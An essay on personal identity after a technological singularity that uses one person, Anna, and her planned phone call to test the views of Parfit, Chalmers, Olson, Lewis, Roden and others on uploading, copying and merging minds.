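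How hard it is to say who someone living after the singularity is depends on which inhabitants a prediction describes. Some people may enter the new era with the brains and bodies they have now. Others may change step by step, by adding devices to their brains or replacing parts of them. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) uses "transhuman" for people partway through such changes and "posthuman" for those who are no longer clearly human by present standards. The rest would run as software from the start, including both machines with no human past and copies of particular people.

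### The people who stay behind

If Anna is one of Vinge's stay-behinds, we have no special reason to doubt that she is still Anna, but the forecast about her could be false. Vinge hoped the new minds would treat the stay-behinds kindly, perhaps even letting them feel like the masters of "godlike slaves". But in his 1998 replies, he thought superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on anyone left behind. He also mentioned a scenario from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which unaltered humans keep the Earth while fierce competition goes on elsewhere. If that competition reached the Earth and killed Anna, the forecast would be wrong, but we would still know whom it was about.

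A forecast that Anna will phone her mother also depends on what happens to her mother. If Anna stays behind but her mother becomes two programs, it is no longer clear what would count as phoning her mother. When a person stays behind, forecasts about her own life are therefore more likely to still make sense than forecasts about her family.

### Ten thousand years of the same mind

Vinge saw a problem for unaltered people too. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. In Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he said his dream in life was to be much smarter and live for ever, but he thought it strange to ask for 10,000 years with a mind of human capacity.

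He must have meant that boredom and habit would leave someone who has had every kind of conversation many times with nothing new to say. He can't have meant that such a mind would run out of new states, because a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a brain can store far more.

She might also escape the loop by forgetting. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguished psychological connectedness from continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an event or carrying out an earlier intention, while continuity needs only overlapping chains of such links. Suppose that each year she loses 3% of her remaining links to her original self. About half are left after 23 years, 5% after a century, and practically none after a thousand years. She need not repeat herself, because the world around her keeps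 changing, but she eventually has about as much in common with her original self as with a distant ancestor.

At that rate, an unaltered person loses less than a hundredth of one per cent of her links overnight, so none of this affects her next morning. But if at bedtime Anna becomes a mind a million times faster than ours, she will live through centuries before morning and may reach the end of the tape.

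Vinge argued that a mind must become greater to live indefinitely, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could then have with "the soul that it was originally". He told Wired that even someone who became twice the person she was, intellectually and emotionally, might wonder whether she was still the same person.

Lack of fellow-feeling is weak evidence that someone has ceased to exist. Most adults feel little in common with the six-month-old baby they once were, yet few believe that the baby died. Lack of fellow-feeling is better evidence about what the later being will do. A greatly enlarged Anna might still be Anna but have no wish to talk to her mother. The sentence about her would then make sense but be false.

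### Two Annas for a week

Vinge's other argument is that a world of the new minds would undermine "the notion of persistent self", which is the bedrock of most people's existence. He expected these minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies, he compared them to bacteria, which exchange genes across a wide range of types, and to companies, which merge and divide without anybody dying. A vast mind might form to solve a hard problem and then break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of human size.

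Merging and dividing do not by themselves prevent forecasts. We can predict that a company will publish its accounts in March even if it buys a rival in February, because lawyers have rules for deciding which company is the successor. We have no such rules for people, since nobody has needed them.

Suppose that at midnight on Monday a machine scans Anna's brain, destroying it, and starts two identical programs, Bea and Clara, each with a body. Both remember going to bed as Anna and believe they are her. On Tuesday at nine, Bea rings their mother while Clara walks on a beach. The following Monday at midnight, the machine merges them into one person, Dora, who remembers both Bea's week and Clara's.

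If Anna's savings of €20,000 double overnight and Bea and Clara split them equally, each has €20,000, so neither is richer than Anna was even though the savings have doubled. When Bea and Clara merge, Dora has €40,000 and may feel richer. Parfit noted a similar puzzle about whether, if a criminal divides before serving a twenty-year sentence, each of the resulting people should serve twenty years or ten.

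Dora could truthfully give two answers about what she was doing on Tuesday at nine. But someone who met Anna on the first Monday and Dora on the second Tuesday would notice nothing odd, because there was one woman each time. If the machine merged Bea and Clara before dawn, even their mother might never learn that there had been two of them. Hutter thought copying would be very easy for a society of software minds and would affect the diversity and value of life well before any singularity.

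### What matters when someone divides

Parfit used a surgical version of the case. Surgeons transplant half of his brain into the body of each of his two identical brothers, and both operations succeed. It seems he could survive as one of the resulting people, as the other, as both, or as neither. Each has an equal claim to be him, so choosing one would be arbitrary. They can't both be him, because one person can't be two different people. Parfit concluded that the best description is that neither is him.

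Parfit argued that dividing in this way is not as bad as death. People have survived with half their brain destroyed, so if only one transplant had succeeded, he would have survived it. His relation to that brother is the same whether or not the other transplant works, so a second success takes away nothing that made the first one survival and only adds a person. He compared fearing division as much as death to fearing a drug that will double one's years of life, except that in division the extra years run at the same time.

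He set this out as a formula:

personal identity = R + U

*R* is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and *U* is the fact that *R* holds between one present person and only one future person. Parfit argued that *U* adds little or no value, because we care about our relation to a future person, not about whether someone similar exists elsewhere. If *R* has most of the value, most of what we want from survival can continue without identity.

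One objection is that Parfit assumed from the start that *R* is what matters. Parfit (1993) answered that he had not yet mentioned *R*, and that his argument relied only on the claims that one person cannot be identical with two and that what matters in survival can hold between one person and two.

Division would still have drawbacks. Parfit imagined that both resulting people would want to write the same book, and that the woman he loved could not give each of them her undivided attention. Bea and Clara's mother could not give each of them her undivided attention either. But one of them could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, each taking pride in the other's success.

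Merging them is relatively easy because they have been apart for only a week. Merging Anna with eleven strangers would be much harder, since their characters and wishes might clash. Parfit discussed a range of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of someone's cells, until the person who wakes resembles somebody else entirely. He thought the question "Shall I survive?" has no answer in the middle of the range, even if we know everything that happens. If Anna's merger falls in the middle of such a range, "Anna will ring her mother" is neither true nor false.

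Even a prediction about an ordinary tomorrow depends on which beings we choose to talk about. Parfit took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel the idea of a day-person, whose existence requires an unbroken stream of consciousness and so ends with sleep. There are as many day-persons now as there are conscious people, and if "Anna" named one of them, no prediction that she would do something tomorrow could come true. Parfit thought day-persons were a poor choice of subject because a night's sleep does not interrupt anything we care about. Anna's mother could make a similar point about a night Anna spent as two people.

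### Uploading quickly and slowly

Uploading means moving a mind from a brain to a computer. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) asked whether an upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the same person as the original. To argue that it would be conscious, he imagined tiny machines replacing a person's neurons one at a time, each behaving exactly like the neuron it replaces. The person's consciousness might vanish when a single neuron is replaced, fade while the person insists that nothing has changed, or stay as it was. He thought the last was by far the most plausible. If he is wrong, an upload could talk and act like the original person without feeling anything.

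He gave arguments for opposite answers on identity. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's brain intact and produces a digital copy. We would naturally say that the biological Dave is still Dave, with a right to his possessions and friends, and that the copy is somebody else. If the copy is not Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into him.

Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with an equivalent circuit every month for a hundred months. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, so he seems to survive them all. If he also survives when the process takes hours or seconds, there seems to be no reason he wouldn't survive when it happens all at once.

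Chalmers was reasonably confident that people survive gradual uploading. He inclined towards thinking that they survive even sudden uploading, but said he would hesitate before trying it. In a 2009 survey that he cites, 931 professional philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person and makes an exact replica from new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards calling it survival, and 31% accepted or leaned towards calling it death.

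If Anna were uploaded gradually over a hundred months, she would have more than eight years of ordinary days during the process, and could call her mother on any of them. But Chalmers's argument requires each replacement part to work exactly like the old one, so it supports her survival only if she keeps thinking as she always did. It doesn't cover the growing mind Vinge describes, because that mind's thinking changes as it grows.

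Growth could make Anna's brain unimportant even if nobody replaced any of its neurons. Hutter thought that if a person joined her brain to a computer, the artificial part would come to dominate and eventually make the biological part superfluous. If the two parts begin equal and the artificial one doubles every year, the brain does less than a thousandth of the work after ten years. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) suspected that if a human were a thousand times more intelligent than the brightest person, we would hardly recognise them as human. They added that attempts to quantify intelligence are highly misleading.

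### The animal in the bed

Eric Olson argued in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living organism and continues to exist for as long as that organism is alive, whatever happens to our memories. When Anna lies in bed thinking about her mother, a human animal with a working brain is lying there, and it seems to be thinking too. It is simpler to say that Anna is that animal, because otherwise there would be two thinkers in the bed and she could not know which one she was.

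On Olson's view, Anna was an animal, and the scan that produced Bea and Clara killed her. If the machine had left her body intact, she would have gone on living, and the programs would have been two other people with her memories. Gradual uploading would also end her life. An animal can live with an artificial hip, but once circuits have replaced everything, no animal is left, even if we can't say in which month it died.

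Many people find this hard to accept, because if surgeons moved Anna's cerebrum to another body, we would expect her to wake up there. Olson thought that the cerebrum is only an organ, and that Anna would stay behind without it, much as she would stay behind without a kidney she had donated. In *We Are Not Human Beings* (2012), Parfit replied to the argument about two thinkers by suggesting that the animal thinks only because it has a part that thinks, and that we are that part.

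The disagreement matters less for Anna's plans than it seems. Olson can accept that we might care about someone who inherits our memories but is not us. He and Parfit would then agree that Anna does not exist on Tuesday, but that she might reasonably want Bea to make the call.

### What stays true about Tuesday

David Lewis held that when a person divides, two people were there all along, sharing one body until the division. Others believe that each of us is a soul or some other indivisible self, separate from the brain. On that view, there is a fact about whether Anna became Bea, Clara or neither. But Parfit pointed out that nobody could discover it, since Bea and Clara would both sincerely claim to be her.

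| Forecast made on Monday | Parfit | Olson | Lewis | Indivisible self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna will wake up on Tuesday | False | False | True, of both | True or false, but nobody could find out |
| Anna will ring her mother on Tuesday | False | False | True of one, false of the other | True or false, but nobody could find out |
| Someone who seems to remember Anna's life will ring her mother | True | True | True | True |
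| Anna's mother will answer the telephone | True | True | True | True |

The forecast about Anna's call fails in different ways on different theories. It is false on Parfit's and Olson's views, and if the self is indivisible, no one can know whether it is true. On Lewis's view it has no single truth value, because "Anna" names two people who will do different things. The number of people in Anna's bed on Monday evening also depends, on his view, on how many programs the machine starts after midnight.

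The last two forecasts have the same answer on every view because they don't say who the caller is. So a forecaster who expects copying can avoid most of the problem by describing the caller without saying who it is, provided that she and her audience agree on what counts as one caller. But if Anna hopes to make the call herself, the new wording may not satisfy her unless Parfit has convinced her that a call from someone with her memories is as good.

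Copying would also complicate forecasts about groups. Veitas and Weinbaum argued that society depends much more on how its members interact than on what each member is like, but the ability to copy oneself is an individual trait that would change how people interact. In an election with one vote per person, for example, a candidate could gain a million votes by making a million copies of herself the day before.

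### Beings that nobody has met

New minds with no human past do not raise the question of whether they are still Anna, but we may not know enough about them to say whether they would be persons at all. The philosopher David Roden made an argument of this kind in *Posthuman Life* (2014), starting from an unusual definition of a posthuman. Modern humans belong to a huge network of people, institutions, tools and domestic animals that depend on one another. According to his disconnection thesis, a being is posthuman if technical change has enabled it to leave that network and act independently of it, or if it descends from such a being. The ancestors of feral pigeons did something similar when they escaped from dovecotes and began to live without keepers.

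In this sense, even a stupid machine might be posthuman if it were self-sufficient. A very intelligent machine that kept working for people and depending on them would not be, so Alexander's obedient superintelligences would not count as posthuman.

Roden concluded that we could learn what posthumans are like only by making them or becoming them. Beings could leave the network in many unrelated ways, so there is no reason to expect them to share anything beyond having left. He also did not think philosophers could work out in advance what every possible mind must have in common with ours, because we do not fully understand even our own experience. For example, people can tell two similar shades of red apart when they see them together, but can't recognise either shade an hour later.

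Roden was more cautious than Yudkowsky, who claimed that none of our default assumptions would survive. Roden said only that we cannot rule out posthumans who lack friendship, selves or language.

In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), the philosopher Reza Negarestani objected to leaving the nature of posthuman minds so open, because we can recognise something as intelligent only by applying standards of thought and action that we already have. If a posthuman need not meet any of these standards, nothing distinguishes a posthuman mind from a thunderstorm, and the claim that such minds could exist no longer means anything.

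Roden has a partial answer, because he required posthumans to be able to pursue their own ends and keep themselves going without human help. But that requirement also makes some forecasts possible. A being that keeps itself going needs energy and some way of repairing itself, and it will probably resist or avoid whatever threatens its supplies. We can predict this without knowing whether it has a self, but we can't predict whether it would have anything like a mother. Roden's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the day-after picture of such beings, but it doesn't apply to an unaltered Anna, who never leaves the network.

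### Knowing what they do and knowing what it is like

In his 1998 comment for Hanson, Bostrom accepted that what posthuman life feels like might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He added that we could still usefully predict much of what posthumans do, or even how they think.

Chalmers retells a thought experiment by Frank Jackson that shows how a person can have one of the two kinds of knowledge without the other. A scientist called Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows everything about the physical processes involved in seeing colour. She doesn't know what it is like to see red, but she could tell you that a driver who sees a red light will usually brake.

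The philosopher L. A. Paul explored what this gap means for our choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagined a woman who could become a vampire. All the woman's friends who have done it say it is wonderful, and that she can't understand until she tries. Some experiences teach us what something is like when we could not have learned it any other way, and some also change what we care about. Becoming a vampire would do both. The woman can't work out how much she would enjoy it by imagining it, and the friends who recommend it now have a vampire's tastes. Paul suggested that she could instead decide whether she wants to find out who she would become.

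Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that we can have good evidence about how an experience will turn out without knowing what it is like. If nearly everyone who moves to a certain town is glad they did, someone who has never been there has a reason to move. This seems right, but it depends on having people to ask. The first person to merge with another mind would have nobody to ask, and those who came later would have to consider whether merging had simply made everyone before them say they liked it.

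Forecasting that the caller will ring her mother at nine does not require knowing any of this. But someone who hopes for that morning usually also wants the caller to enjoy the call, and perhaps to feel what Anna would have felt. If Anna has stayed as she is, she already has a fair idea of what that would be like, because she rang her mother last week.
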